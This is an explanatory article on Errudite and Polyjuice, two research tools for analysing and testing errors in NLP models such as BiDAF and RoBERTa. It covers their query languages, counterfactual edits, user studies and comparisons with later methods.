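# Errudite and Polyjuice: Tools by Tongshuang Wu, Daniel Weld and Colleagues for Analysing Errors in Language Models

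## Why the analysis of model errors needed better tools

Errudite and Polyjuice are open-source research tools for error analysis, the study of when, how and why a model gives wrong outputs. Tongshuang Wu, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, built them with Marco Tulio Ribeiro of Microsoft Research and her two advisers, Jeffrey Heer and Daniel Weld. Errudite (2019) lets an analyst define a kind of error exactly, count it over a whole dataset and test its suspected cause. Polyjuice (2021) generates edited versions of a sentence so that people can check how a language model responds to small changes in its input.

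Wu is the first author of both papers. Heer and Weld co-chaired the committee for her 2022 dissertation, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, and Ribeiro sat on it. Wu (2022) distinguishes "accurate" models, which rank high on leaderboards, from "successful" ones, which work well in real use. For instance, a chatbot should not give unfair replies to certain kinds of question, and a translation system should not neglect languages with little data for the sake of a perfect score in English. She blames the gap mainly on developers who give too little thought to human needs while they build and test a model, and she proposes tools that let people break down and examine the data. The same concern motivates both Errudite and Polyjuice.

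### Four tasks and the models of the time

The evidence comes from four tasks, all of them standard in language research around 2020:

- Reading comprehension: the model answers a question by copying out a stretch of a passage. To "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?" the right answer is "Murray Gold".
- Sentiment analysis: the model labels a text positive or negative. "It is great for kids" is positive.
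- Natural language inference (NLI): the model decides whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors" and contradicts "Students are on the soccer field".
- Duplicate-question detection, or QQP, after the Quora Question Pairs dataset: the model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?" do.

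For reading comprehension, the Errudite team studied BiDAF (Bi-Directional Attention Flow), a neural network from 2016 that researchers used as a strong baseline. They tested it on questions from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles, and it gave exactly the expected answer 68% of the time. The Polyjuice experiments on the other three tasks used RoBERTa, a language model that developers first train on a large body of general text and then fine-tune, or train further, on labelled examples of a single task. General-purpose models have since displaced such single-task systems, so the scores from 2019 to 2021 are useful as evidence of what the tools could find but can't predict how well a 2026 model would do.

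### What a single score leaves out

Developers usually set aside part of a dataset, train the model on the rest, and report its accuracy on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same source and share its quirks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point to SNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples but often occur in contradictions. A model can learn this pattern and score well on the test without comparing the two sentences in each example.

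Researchers can easily measure how much such patterns help a model. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a network on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. Without the first sentence, the network couldn't judge how the two were related, but it still classified 69% of the test pairs correctly. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35%.

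In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh introduced CheckList, a method for finding failures in models that score well. It borrows behavioural testing from software engineering. The analyst treats the model as a black box and tests one capability at a time, using a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known answers, often produced from a template. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the city named in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive.

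Models with high benchmark scores did badly on the tests. RoBERTa and the older BERT both beat human accuracy on QQP, with about 91% correct. But when they had to distinguish asking whether someone is an adviser from asking whether that person used to be one, BERT failed on 62% of the pairs and RoBERTa on 97%. Sentiment analysis allows a closer comparison, because the ordinary test data also includes sentences with a negation. BERT and RoBERTa models were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of those, but on sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74% of the time and RoBERTa 30%. Given passages of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", a reading-comprehension model with a benchmark score of 93.2 named the man as the doctor in 89% of them. When the sexes were reversed, it wrongly named the woman in 3%.

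Every sentence from a template shares one construction, so a failure rate of 97% applies only to that construction and does not estimate how often real users would meet the problem. Testers also have to think of a capability before they can test it. CheckList still helped people. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who had the list of capabilities and the template tools wrote an average of 13.5 tests each and found 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 5.8 tests and 2.2 bugs for those without them. Each condition had only six people, and they rated the severity of their own findings, though a new rater reached nearly the same totals.

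At a 2015 workshop, Weld had already argued that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without making real progress. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a retrospective on a well-known test of common sense, records his argument and concludes that he and several other early doubters were right.

### Sorting errors by hand

Developers who want to know more than a model's score usually read a sample of its wrong predictions and sort them by likely cause. The inventors of BiDAF did this with 50 of its errors, using categories such as "imprecise answer boundaries" and "paraphrase".

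In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers that contain analyses of this kind and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5. Four of the ten papers used exactly 50. The samples often covered less than 5% of the model's errors. The percentages in *Errudite* imply that BiDAF made roughly 3,400 errors on SQuAD's validation questions, of which 50 is about 1.5%.

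Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 5 of 50 sampled errors fall in some category, the best estimate of the category's share of all errors is 10%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts) runs from about 4% to 21%. Out of 3,400 errors, that is between about 150 and 730. If a second category has 8 of the 50, its interval runs from about 8% to 29%, which overlaps the first too much to tell which category is more common. Developers often sample errors to find this out, so that they know what to fix first. Even with 200 errors, the largest sample in the survey, a category with 20 cases has an interval from about 7% to 15%.

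A bigger sample would fix this but would require more reading. It would not fix the other faults that Wu and colleagues identify, one of which is vagueness. "The model is bad on long questions" doesn't specify how long a question must be to count as long, so two researchers who draw the line at different places will count different errors under the same name. Neither can check the other's figure, or apply the category to a new model and be sure of counting the same thing.

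Another fault lies in looking only at errors. A sample of wrong predictions can estimate what share of the errors belongs to a category. To decide whether the category is a weak spot, the developer needs the reverse, the share of the category that the model gets wrong, and the two are related by Bayes' rule:

P(error | category) = P(category | error) × P(error) / P(category)

A sample of errors cannot show what share of all the questions a category makes up. BiDAF missed the exact answer on 32% of questions. If a category accounts for 10% of those errors and also makes up 10% of all questions, the model fails on 32% of the category, which matches its overall rate. If the category makes up 5% of all questions, the failure rate is 64%, and the developer has found a weakness. If it makes up 20%, the failure rate is 16%. The model then handles the category better than average, but a researcher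 who reads only the errors may still spend a month trying to fix it.

The cause of an error is also hard to identify by reading. The passage behind the Doctor Who question mentions that John Debney arranged the theme in 1996 and that Murray Gold provided a new arrangement for the return of the series in 2005. BiDAF answered "John Debney". The presence of a second person's name may have caused the error, or the model may have failed to combine information from more than one sentence. Both explanations could be right, or neither. An analyst sorting errors by hand will tend to write down whichever explanation comes to mind first. Rereading the passage will not show whether that explanation is right, but removing Debney's name and running the model again might.

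### Editing the input

Such an edit produces a counterfactual, a changed version of an input used to see what the model would have done had the input been different. The edit can change the correct label, the model's prediction, or both, and the two are easily confused. Turning "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids" changes the correct label from positive to negative, and the test checks whether the model's prediction changes too. A model is brittle if, after a small edit, it changes its answer when it should not, or keeps its answer when it should change it.

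Researchers were already writing counterfactuals by hand before Polyjuice. Gardner and colleagues used them to test models. They defined a contrast set as a sample of correctly labelled inputs that lie within a small distance of an original input, usually chosen so that their labels differ from the original's. Because there is no agreed measure of distance between sentences, they relied on researchers who knew each dataset well to make small edits to its test examples. They then measured consistency, which for a single edit per original is the share of pairs where the model is right on both the original and its edit.

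They did this for ten datasets, and scores fell on all of them. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy went from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that requires arithmetic and counting, a specialised model's score dropped from 79.9 to 54.2. They also tested people on four of the datasets to see whether the edited examples were simply harder. Human accuracy barely moved on the film reviews (94.3% to 93.9%), but on one reading dataset people lost nearly 7 points where the model lost 15, so difficulty may explain part of the fall there. Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast sets can reveal a model's flaws but can't show that it has none, because a model that passes may still fail on a similar sentence that nobody wrote.

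Kaushik and colleagues also used hand-made edits for training. Adding labelled counterfactuals to a model's training data is called counterfactual augmentation. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. Simple models trained on the original reviews had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of blame. A worker who turns a favourable review of a romantic film into a hostile one has no reason to change the word "romantic", so the word then appears equally under both labels and stops being a clue.

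BERT trained on 1,700 original reviews and their 1,700 revisions scored 95.1% on revised test reviews, while BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 86.1%. Both models had the same number of training reviews, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the difference. On original test reviews, the model trained with revisions did slightly worse, scoring 88.5% against 90.2%.

Writing the edits by hand was also slow. Workers in the pilot studies spent about five minutes on each review and four on each NLI sentence, and the project cost nearly $10,800. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) observe that people also overlook some edits. An annotator may readily turn "great" into "not great" but never think of changing "kids" to "no one". To avoid both problems, they generated the edits automatically and left people to label them.

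Feature attribution is another way to understand a prediction, and it doesn't require the analyst to write any edits. It gives each input word a score that estimates how much the word contributed to the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method for many kinds of models. The scores are quick to read, but whether they help an analyst understand the prediction depends on what an explanation is expected to provide.

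Weld and Gagan Bansal argue in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) that people need to understand AI systems before trusting them with important decisions, because a model can do well on test data for bad reasons. One highly accurate model of pneumonia risk had learned that asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying, probably because asthma patients received prompt and aggressive treatment. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to the input will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. A user who knows only that a word has an importance score of 0.2 still has to replace the word and run the model to find out what it will answer.

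## Errudite: defining a group of errors and testing its cause

Wu and colleagues built Errudite on three principles to address problems they had found in hand-sorted samples of errors. First, an analyst should define a suspected weakness precisely enough that anyone else would pick out the same examples. If the suspected weakness is long questions, the definition needs a cut-off, such as 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Second, the analyst should measure the weakness over the whole dataset, including the examples the model got right. Third, before blaming a feature of the input for the errors, the analyst should change that feature and run the model again.

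### The query language

Analysts write their definitions in a small query language with three kinds of parts: targets, attribute extractors and operators.

Targets are the pieces of text that a query can refer to. For reading comprehension, they include the question (`q`), the passage, or context (`c`), the correct answer, or ground truth (`g`), and the answer of a model m (`p(m)`). An analyst can also pick out smaller pieces, such as `sentence(g)`, the sentence of the passage that contains the correct answer.

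Attribute extractors compute a property of a target. `length(q)` counts the tokens in the question, `ENT(g)` gives the type of named entity in the correct answer, such as a person or a date, and `overlap(q, sentence(g))` gives the share of the question's tokens that also appear in the sentence containing the answer. For the Doctor Who question, these are 9, PERSON and 0.25. Other extractors measure how well the model did. `exact_match(m)` records whether its answer was exactly right, and `f1(m)` scores the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

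Operators are the usual symbols for comparison, arithmetic and logic. They join the other parts into a condition, and the examples that meet it form a group.

Many of the attributes come from software that tags parts of speech and named entities, and this software makes mistakes. Even a precise query can therefore put an example in the wrong group, for instance because the software tagged a surname as a place. But a second researcher who runs the same query with the same software will get the same examples, including the mistakes, and this consistency can't be expected when people sort examples by hand.

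### Does BiDAF get distracted?

Four of the ten experts who later tried Errudite suggested that BiDAF could identify the type of answer a question called for but often picked the wrong entity of that type, as when it answered "John Debney" instead of "Murray Gold". Wu and colleagues turned this explanation for the model's errors into a five-line query called `is_distracted`. The table shows each condition in the query and BiDAF's accuracy on the examples that remain after applying it.

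| Lines | Condition | In plain words | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | All questions | 68% |
| 1 | `ENT(g) != ""` | The correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| 2–3 | `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | The passage has more tokens of that entity type than the answer alone accounts for | 79% |
| 4 | `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | The model's answer is of the same type as the correct one | 88% |
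| 5 | `f1(m) == 0` | The model's answer has no word in common with the correct one | 0% (192 errors) |

The rows above the last one make the experts' idea look much weaker. BiDAF does better than usual when the answer is an entity, and only one point worse than that higher score when the passage also contains other entities of the same type. The last row alone would probably suggest that the experts were right, because its 192 wrong answers, 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors, all fit their description.

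Wu and colleagues also cite the 88% as a sign that BiDAF handles distractors well, but it is poor evidence. An exactly correct answer always has the correct type, so line 4 removes only wrong predictions and accuracy has to rise. Of every 100 questions that pass lines 1 to 3, BiDAF gets 79 right. For those 79 to make up 88% of what is left, line 4 must remove about 10 of the 21 wrong answers. In the remaining 11 or so, roughly half of the errors on these questions, BiDAF chose an entity of the right type.

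The drop from 80% to 79% is more informative, because lines 2 and 3 depend only on the passage and the correct answer, not on what BiDAF did. But the 79% group is part of the 80% group, so comparing them can understate the effect of distractors. If half of the entity questions have a possible distractor in the passage, BiDAF must be right on about 81% of the other half, and distractors hardly matter. If nine in ten have one, it must be right on about 89% of the rest, and distractors matter a good deal. One more query, for entity questions without a distractor, would measure that accuracy directly.

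A reader can also find a flaw in the query. Lines 2 and 3 count a second mention of the correct answer as a possible distractor, so a passage that names Murray Gold twice and nobody else would pass. Readers could not notice this if an analyst had simply labelled the category "distractors".

### Rewriting a whole group

Distractors might still have caused the 192 errors, even if they do little harm to BiDAF's accuracy overall. Users can test this with Errudite's rewrite rules, which make the same kind of edit to every example in a group. The rules work like search-and-replace, except that they can also match grammatical tags. For example, one rule changes "who" to "what person" wherever a verb follows.

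For the distractors, Wu and colleagues used the rule `rewrite(c, STRING(p(m)) → "#")`, which replaces the text of BiDAF's wrong answer with a meaningless "#" wherever it occurs in the passage. In the Doctor Who passage "John Debney" disappears, leaving Murray Gold and Ron Grainer, who wrote the original theme. They then ran BiDAF again on all 192 passages:

- In 91 cases it gave the correct answer.
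- In 56 cases it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another entity of the same type.
- In 45 cases it chose the same place in the passage as before, now occupied by the "#".

The 56 cases also fit the distractor explanation, since a passage may contain several distractors and the rule removes only one. In the 45 cases, the entity cannot have been the whole cause, because the surrounding words alone led to the same choice.

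The 91 corrected answers are nearly half of the group but only about 2.7% of BiDAF's errors. Fixing all 91 would raise the model's exact-match score by less than one percentage point.

It is also unclear how many of the 91 errors were due to distraction. The rule removes the model's first answer and so pushes it towards a different one, and the correct answer may often have been second-ranked for reasons unrelated to entity types. Two controls would help, but Wu and colleagues report neither. One would apply the same rule to errors in which BiDAF's answer was of the wrong type. If nearly half of those also became correct, a shared type would not explain the result. The other would replace an unrelated phrase with "#" to see how often BiDAF changes its answer after any disturbance.

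### Suggested queries

Errudite's interface helps analysts who don't know what to query by drawing histograms of any attribute, with the share of errors marked in each bar. In the `is_distracted` group, for example, people and plain numbers are more common than among entity answers overall, and organisations are less common.

It also suggests queries when an analyst highlights some text. If the analyst highlights "John" in BiDAF's answer, the suggestions include answers that begin with a proper noun, answers that begin with a person's name, and answers of the same type as the correct one. Errudite ranks the candidate patterns by a usefulness score:

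score = error rate in the group / |coverage − 50%|

Coverage is the share of the dataset that falls in the group. The proper-noun pattern has an error rate of 27.1% and covers 35.7% of the dataset. That coverage is 14.3 points from half, so the pattern scores 27.1 / 14.3 = 1.90. The person pattern has an error rate of 22.1% but covers only 10.3%, and scores 0.56.

The formula helps analysts avoid patterns that match only a handful of examples or nearly all of them, but it can also mislead. The top-ranked pattern here comes first because it is common, even though its error rate is lower than BiDAF's overall rate of 32%. Rare but serious weaknesses get low scores. In a dataset of questions about pictures, the pattern "how many" followed by an adjective had an error rate of 62.9%, but it covered only 0.6% of the questions and scored 1.27.

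Errudite also helps analysts write rewrite rules. When an analyst edits one example by hand, such as by changing "Who" to "What person", Errudite generates several general rules that would produce the edit, tries them on 100 random examples and suggests the best five.

One participant in the user study used a rewrite rule to investigate why BiDAF did badly on "why" questions. He saw that its answers were too long and usually had the correct answer in the middle. Answers to "what" questions were shorter, so he wrote a rule that replaced "Why" and the verb after it with "What is the reason that". Of the 151 questions it changed, 46 got a shorter answer and 6 a longer one. The F1 score improved on 19, and in 13 of those the answer had shrunk to roughly the correct one. The wording of the question explains some of BiDAF's errors on "why" questions, but not most of them. The rule also makes some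 questions ungrammatical. For example, "Why is Priestley usually given credit" loses its "is". Fixed rules often have this problem, which is one reason to generate edits with a language model, as Polyjuice does.

### The study with ten experts

The ten participants had each developed one to six reading-comprehension models. Four were graduate students and six were researchers or engineers in industry. Each spent 90 minutes using Errudite to analyse BiDAF on SQuAD, and rated the experience on five-point scales.

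Participants first had to reproduce the hand-made error categories of BiDAF's inventors over the whole validation set. For "imprecise answer boundaries", their average confidence that they had captured the published meaning was 4.8 out of 5. Yet their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all BiDAF's errors (about 460 to 1,520 examples). One participant counted answers off by at most two tokens at either end, which gave 22.1%. Another counted any inexact answer with an F1 score above 0.7, which gave 13.8%. Participants were less confident about errors that involve several sentences (2.8), because they found the original description too vague. Six of the ten disagreed with the published example of a "paraphrase" error.

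Experts who read the same description of a simple-sounding category produced groups that differed threefold in size, and they didn't suspect the difference. This is the study's strongest result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tool. Errudite can't determine which definition is best, but people who share their queries can at least see where they disagree.

Participants then explored the model freely while thinking aloud, and reported an average of 2.1 findings each. One confirmed that BiDAF often goes wrong when a sentence without the answer shares many words with the question. This group contains about 18% of BiDAF's errors. Those who had thought distractors caused the errors dropped or revised that explanation after building the groups.

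They rated Errudite 4.9 for making findings easier to reach than existing methods do, and rated their confidence in the findings 4.0. The query language scored 4.8 and the histograms 4.3, while query suggestions and rewrite rules scored 3.6 each. Wu and colleagues suspect that rewrite rules take longer to learn than one session allows. A few people worried that the edits might have unintended side effects.

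Users rated all these benefits themselves. Unlike the CheckList study, this one had no comparison group analysing BiDAF without Errudite, so the claim that Errudite allows better analysis with less effort rests on those ratings.

### Use by other researchers

In her dissertation, Wu mentions two groups of outside users. One is a question-answering team at Apple, where she had been an intern. The other is a group of researchers working on relation extraction, in which a model decides how two people, organisations or other things in a sentence are related, for example as husband and wife. These researchers are very probably Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), who extended Errudite to relation extraction in *TACRED Revisited*. TACRED is a large dataset for the task.

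Alt and colleagues first checked the labels of the examples that were hardest for models. About half the labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the average score of 49 models from 62.1 to 70.1. They then read the 1,017 remaining errors. In 109 of these, the predicted relation did hold, but for some other person or thing in the sentence, which again suggests that distractors misled the models. But when they used a query to collect every sentence with a possible distractor, all four models they tested had error rates on that group close to their overall rates. The models did worse on relations between people and places, and on relations between two things of the same type, such as parent and child. As with BiDAF, distractors seemed more important when only errors were examined than when correct predictions were also counted.

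Their rewrites were better designed than the one for BiDAF because they compared two edits, one deleting the words between the two related things and the other deleting the words outside them. On pairs of the same type, the score of the model SpanBERT, whose input hides the names, fell from 89.2 to 47.7 without the words between and to 58.2 without the words outside. The score of KnowBERT, whose input includes the names, fell from 89.4 to 49.0 and 83.8 respectively. Both models rely on the words in between, but only SpanBERT relies heavily on the rest of the sentence.

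Wu and colleagues released Errudite's graphical interface as is, and it supports only reading comprehension and questions about pictures. For other tasks, users have to write code in notebooks, which lack the interface's suggestions. The package also requires Python 3.6, which stopped receiving updates in 2021.

### Letting language models name the errors

More recent tools use a language model to invent the categories, which saves people from writing queries and works on free-form answers. In *CLEAR*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) have one model criticise every answer of another, then group the criticisms into recurring issues and count them. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models into 17 categories. The most common was leaving out something that the task required. Both methods fall short of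 Errudite's three principles. They define categories in short, ordinary-language descriptions that a model has to interpret for each example. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the results, another model chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time, but a random alternative is easy to reject. In a harder test on 297 examples, *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* by Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) found that strong models of the time identified the same problem as a human annotator in about two thirds of cases. CLEAR covers the whole dataset, but ErrorMap looks only at failures, and the 7,000 were a sample of about 10% of them. Neither method gives a failure rate for a type of question, because a category like "calculation error" contains no correct answers to compare with, and neither edits the input to test the cause it proposes.

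Such categories may still help people foresee failures. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would rely on GPT-3.5-turbo for each of a set of multiple-choice questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again about the same questions. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when it would fail. An earlier study using the same descriptions found no gain in how accurately people answered questions with the model's help, but people can know that a model is unreliable on a question without knowing the answer themselves. The 2025 study had no untaught group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Results also varied widely by subject, with accuracy rising from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but falling from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios,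 where people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions.

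## Polyjuice: generating edited versions of a sentence

Unlike Errudite's fixed rewrite rules, Polyjuice uses a language model to write each edit, so the new words can fit the sentence around them.

Before Polyjuice, researchers usually chose a purpose first and then produced only edits that served it. Gardner and colleagues mostly wrote edits that changed the correct label, while automatic generators built for explanation searched for edits that changed the model's prediction. Wu and colleagues designed Polyjuice to generate many kinds of edit without reference to any task, so that users can then select the ones that suit their purpose.

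For example, Polyjuice can turn "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids", "It is great for no one", "It is great for adults" and "It is scary for kids". Someone who wants edits that change the correct label would keep the two negations. Someone testing whether a sentiment model overreacts to harmless changes would keep the one about adults. If the model still predicts "positive" for "It is scary for kids", that edit exposes a mistake, but a generator that keeps only edits that change the prediction would discard it.

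Wu and colleagues set four aims for the edits. Each edit should be close to the original, so the user can trace a change in the model's output to a small change in the input. It should also be fluent, meaning grammatical and sensible, because people prefer to reason about alternatives that could easily have happened. The user should be able to control the kind of edit and its position. The edits of one sentence should also be diverse.

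These aims conflict. Swapping single words keeps the edits close to the original but makes them similar to one another, while free rewriting produces more varied edits that stray further from the original. Asking for a negation where none fits may produce nonsense, and a strict fluency check removes surprising edits along with broken ones.

### From a sentence to an edit

Polyjuice is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues a text one token at a time, so Wu and colleagues laid out each edit as a text with four parts, separated by special markers:

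1. The original sentence: `It is great for kids.`
2. A control code, which names the kind of edit: `negation`
3. The sentence with blanks: `It is ____ great for ____.`
4. The fillings, in order: `not`, `children`

Putting the fillings into the blanks gives "It is not great for children." Because the fillings come last, the model can use the words on both sides of each blank and the words it is replacing.

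A user can supply one, two or three of these parts, and Polyjuice completes the rest. Given only the original sentence, it generates the code, the blanks and the fillings. Given a code as well, it generates the blanks and the fillings, and given all three, it only fills the blanks. Blanks can be any size, up to the whole sentence. For example, Polyjuice can fill the blanks in `It ____ great ____.` with "is not" and "for children".

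There are eight control codes. The examples below all edit "A dog is embraced by the woman."

| Code | Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| negation | Adds or changes a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | Changes a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | Moves or swaps phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| lexical | Replaces one word or noun phrase with another of the same grammatical type | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
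| resemantic | Replaces a short phrase and keeps the rest of the structure | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | Adds a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| delete | Removes a short phrase | A dog is embraced. |
| restructure | Changes the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

None of the codes specifies what should happen to the correct label or to a model's prediction. A negation usually turns a positive review into a negative one, but it rarely changes the topic of a news story.

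### Training on pairs of sentences

Wu and colleagues trained Polyjuice on six existing collections of paired sentences and on similar sentences they found in three other datasets. The collections include Gardner's contrast sets, the film reviews that Kaushik's workers revised, a large set of paraphrases, and WinoGrande, a common-sense test whose paired sentences differ in one key word.

They left out data that would overlap with their own experiments: the contrast set of film reviews, Kaushik's revised NLI sentences and everything based on Quora questions. The separation was incomplete, because they trained Polyjuice on about 1,700 of Kaushik's revised film reviews and later tested sentiment models on reviews from the same collection.

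A program gave each pair of sentences a code by comparing their words and grammar. It coded an added "not" or "supposedly" as negation, and words that had moved as shuffle. When a pair contained several changes, the program used the one that most altered the meaning of its phrase, as measured by SBERT, a model for comparing the meanings of texts. For example, changing "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for children" counts as negation, because adding "not" alters the meaning more than replacing "kids" with "children".

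Wu and colleagues took at most 10,000 examples of each code from any one dataset, which gave them 186,451 pairs. The number of pairs per code was still uneven, with 44,750 lexical pairs but only 9,549 negations and 3,462 quantifiers. Another 32,529 pairs carried a ninth label, "global", which is missing from the published list of codes. The team then blanked out each pair in several ways, from only the changed words to the whole sentence. This produced 657,144 prompts, about 3.5 per pair. Fine-tuning took around eight hours on two graphics cards.

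Some combinations of code and blanks still produce nonsense, so a filter removes the worst results. It uses the original GPT-2 to compute the log-probability of the sentence before and after the edit. The filter drops the edit if the log-probability of either the whole sentence or the changed part falls by more than 10. With natural logarithms, a fall of 10 means that the new text is about 22,000 times less probable than the old one (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000). The filter measures only how ordinary a text is and does not use the model that the user wants to test.

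### How good the edits are

To measure closeness and diversity, Wu and colleagues edited 300 sentences with Polyjuice and with three models they had not fine-tuned for editing. GPT-2 continued each sentence from its first two words. RoBERTa filled blanks with single words, and T5, a language model from Google, filled them with phrases. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Model | Word edits, relative to length | Changes to the grammar tree | Overlap between edits of the same sentence (self-BLEU) |
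|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.47 |
| Polyjuice | 0.25 | 2.13 | 0.34 |
| T5 | printed as "9,52", probably a misprint | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 0.70 | 6.35 | 0.18 |

Polyjuice balances closeness to the original sentence with variety among its edits better than the other models do, though it is not the best on any single measure. RoBERTa stays closer to the original, but its edits resemble each other. T5's edits are more varied, partly because its input omits the words that each blank replaces. In place of "for kids", T5 generated "idea" and "to meet you", while Polyjuice generated "for any audience". The test favours Polyjuice on diversity, though, because Wu and colleagues ran Polyjuice with every control code in turn and the other models had no codes.

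To measure fluency, Wu and colleagues asked crowd workers whether edits were "likely written by native speakers". The workers accepted 78% of the edits of film-review sentences, 76% for Quora questions and 86% for NLI sentences, with 300 edits in each set. Without ratings of the original sentences, it is unclear how far the edits fall short of human writing. But because the workers rejected up to a quarter of the edits, a person needs to check Polyjuice's output.

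The control codes were helpful but unreliable. For each code, Wu and colleagues ran 300 prompts and counted a success if at least one of the top three results was the right kind of edit. They compared Polyjuice with a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned without the codes. On average, the codes raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. The rate rose from 5% to 47% for negation, but only from 50% to 56% for quantifiers.

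They give three common causes of failure:

- The code conflicts with the blanks. In "a dog is embraced by a ____", the blank leaves no natural place for "not".
- The sentence has nothing for the code to work on. "The movie is good" has no two phrases to shuffle.
- One feature of the sentence attracts most edits whatever the code. In "two dogs are running", Polyjuice tends to change "two".

The model's tendency to change number words may also explain why quantifier edits were so common when no control code was given. A careful user can avoid conflicting blanks and unsuitable codes, so the success rate may be higher in practice than in this test.

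### Comparison with later generators

Many later generators aim to change a particular model's prediction, which is a narrower goal than Polyjuice's. MiCE, which appeared at about the same time as Polyjuice, blanks out the words that most influenced the prediction, and a fine-tuned T5 fills the gaps to suit a different label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that this ties the edits closely to the model under study, whereas with Polyjuice the model's predictions are used only to filter finished edits.

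More recent methods prompt a general-purpose language model to edit a text, using instructions in ordinary language. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, describe this as an alternative to the fine-tuning that Polyjuice required. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, FIZLE, in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. FIZLE instructs the model to make minimal changes that would move a text from one label to another.

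*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) supplemented such prompts with a list of the words that mattered most to a classifier, identified by feature attribution, and with examples of edits that had already changed its prediction. Polyjuice did badly in these tests, as it had in an earlier comparison in *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023). The CREST method trains one model to choose the words to replace and another to replace them. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtained very different figures for Polyjuice. The table shows how often the edits changed the predicted label.

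| Test | Texts | Polyjuice | A later method in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treviso and colleagues | Film reviews | 37% | 93% (CREST) |
| | NLI | 42% | 81% (CREST) |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Film reviews | 97% | almost 100% (FIZLE with GPT-4o) |
| | News stories | 73% | 90% (FIZLE with GPT-4o) |
| | NLI | 96% | 79% (FIZLE with GPT-4o) |
| Wang and colleagues | News stories | 19% | 94–96% (FitCF with Llama3-8B) |
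| | Film-review sentences | 29% | almost 100% (FitCF with Llama3-8B) |

Polyjuice reached 97% on film reviews, but it had practically written new ones. The edited reviews had a similarity in meaning of only 0.25 to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In Treviso's test, its versions were about half as long as the originals. Wu and colleagues had trained it on single sentences, with a limit of 120 tokens, and the reviews averaged 184. The rate also depends on how many edits a researcher generates for each text and which one they keep.

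FitCF's figures also need to be treated with caution, because Wang and colleagues had the same language model write the edits and decide whether the label had changed. Llama3-8B, which produced the best results, classified only 72% of the news stories correctly. When they used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B for both jobs, FitCF's rate on news fell to between 39% and 77%, so the choice of language model matters a great deal. Still, the gap between FitCF and Polyjuice on film-review sentences is too large for the judge alone to explain, and FitCF also changed fewer words in those sentences.

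A high flip rate shows that a method is good at changing predictions, which Wu and colleagues did not train Polyjuice to do, but not that its edits are more useful for finding errors. Suppose an edit turns "It is great for kids" into "It is great for no one", and a sentiment model predicts "positive" for both. The tester has found a mistake, because the correct label has changed and the prediction has not, but the edit counts as a failure in the table. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguish edits for training data, which should change the correct label, from edits for explanation, which should change the model's prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds that flip rates and similarity scores do not measure whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do.

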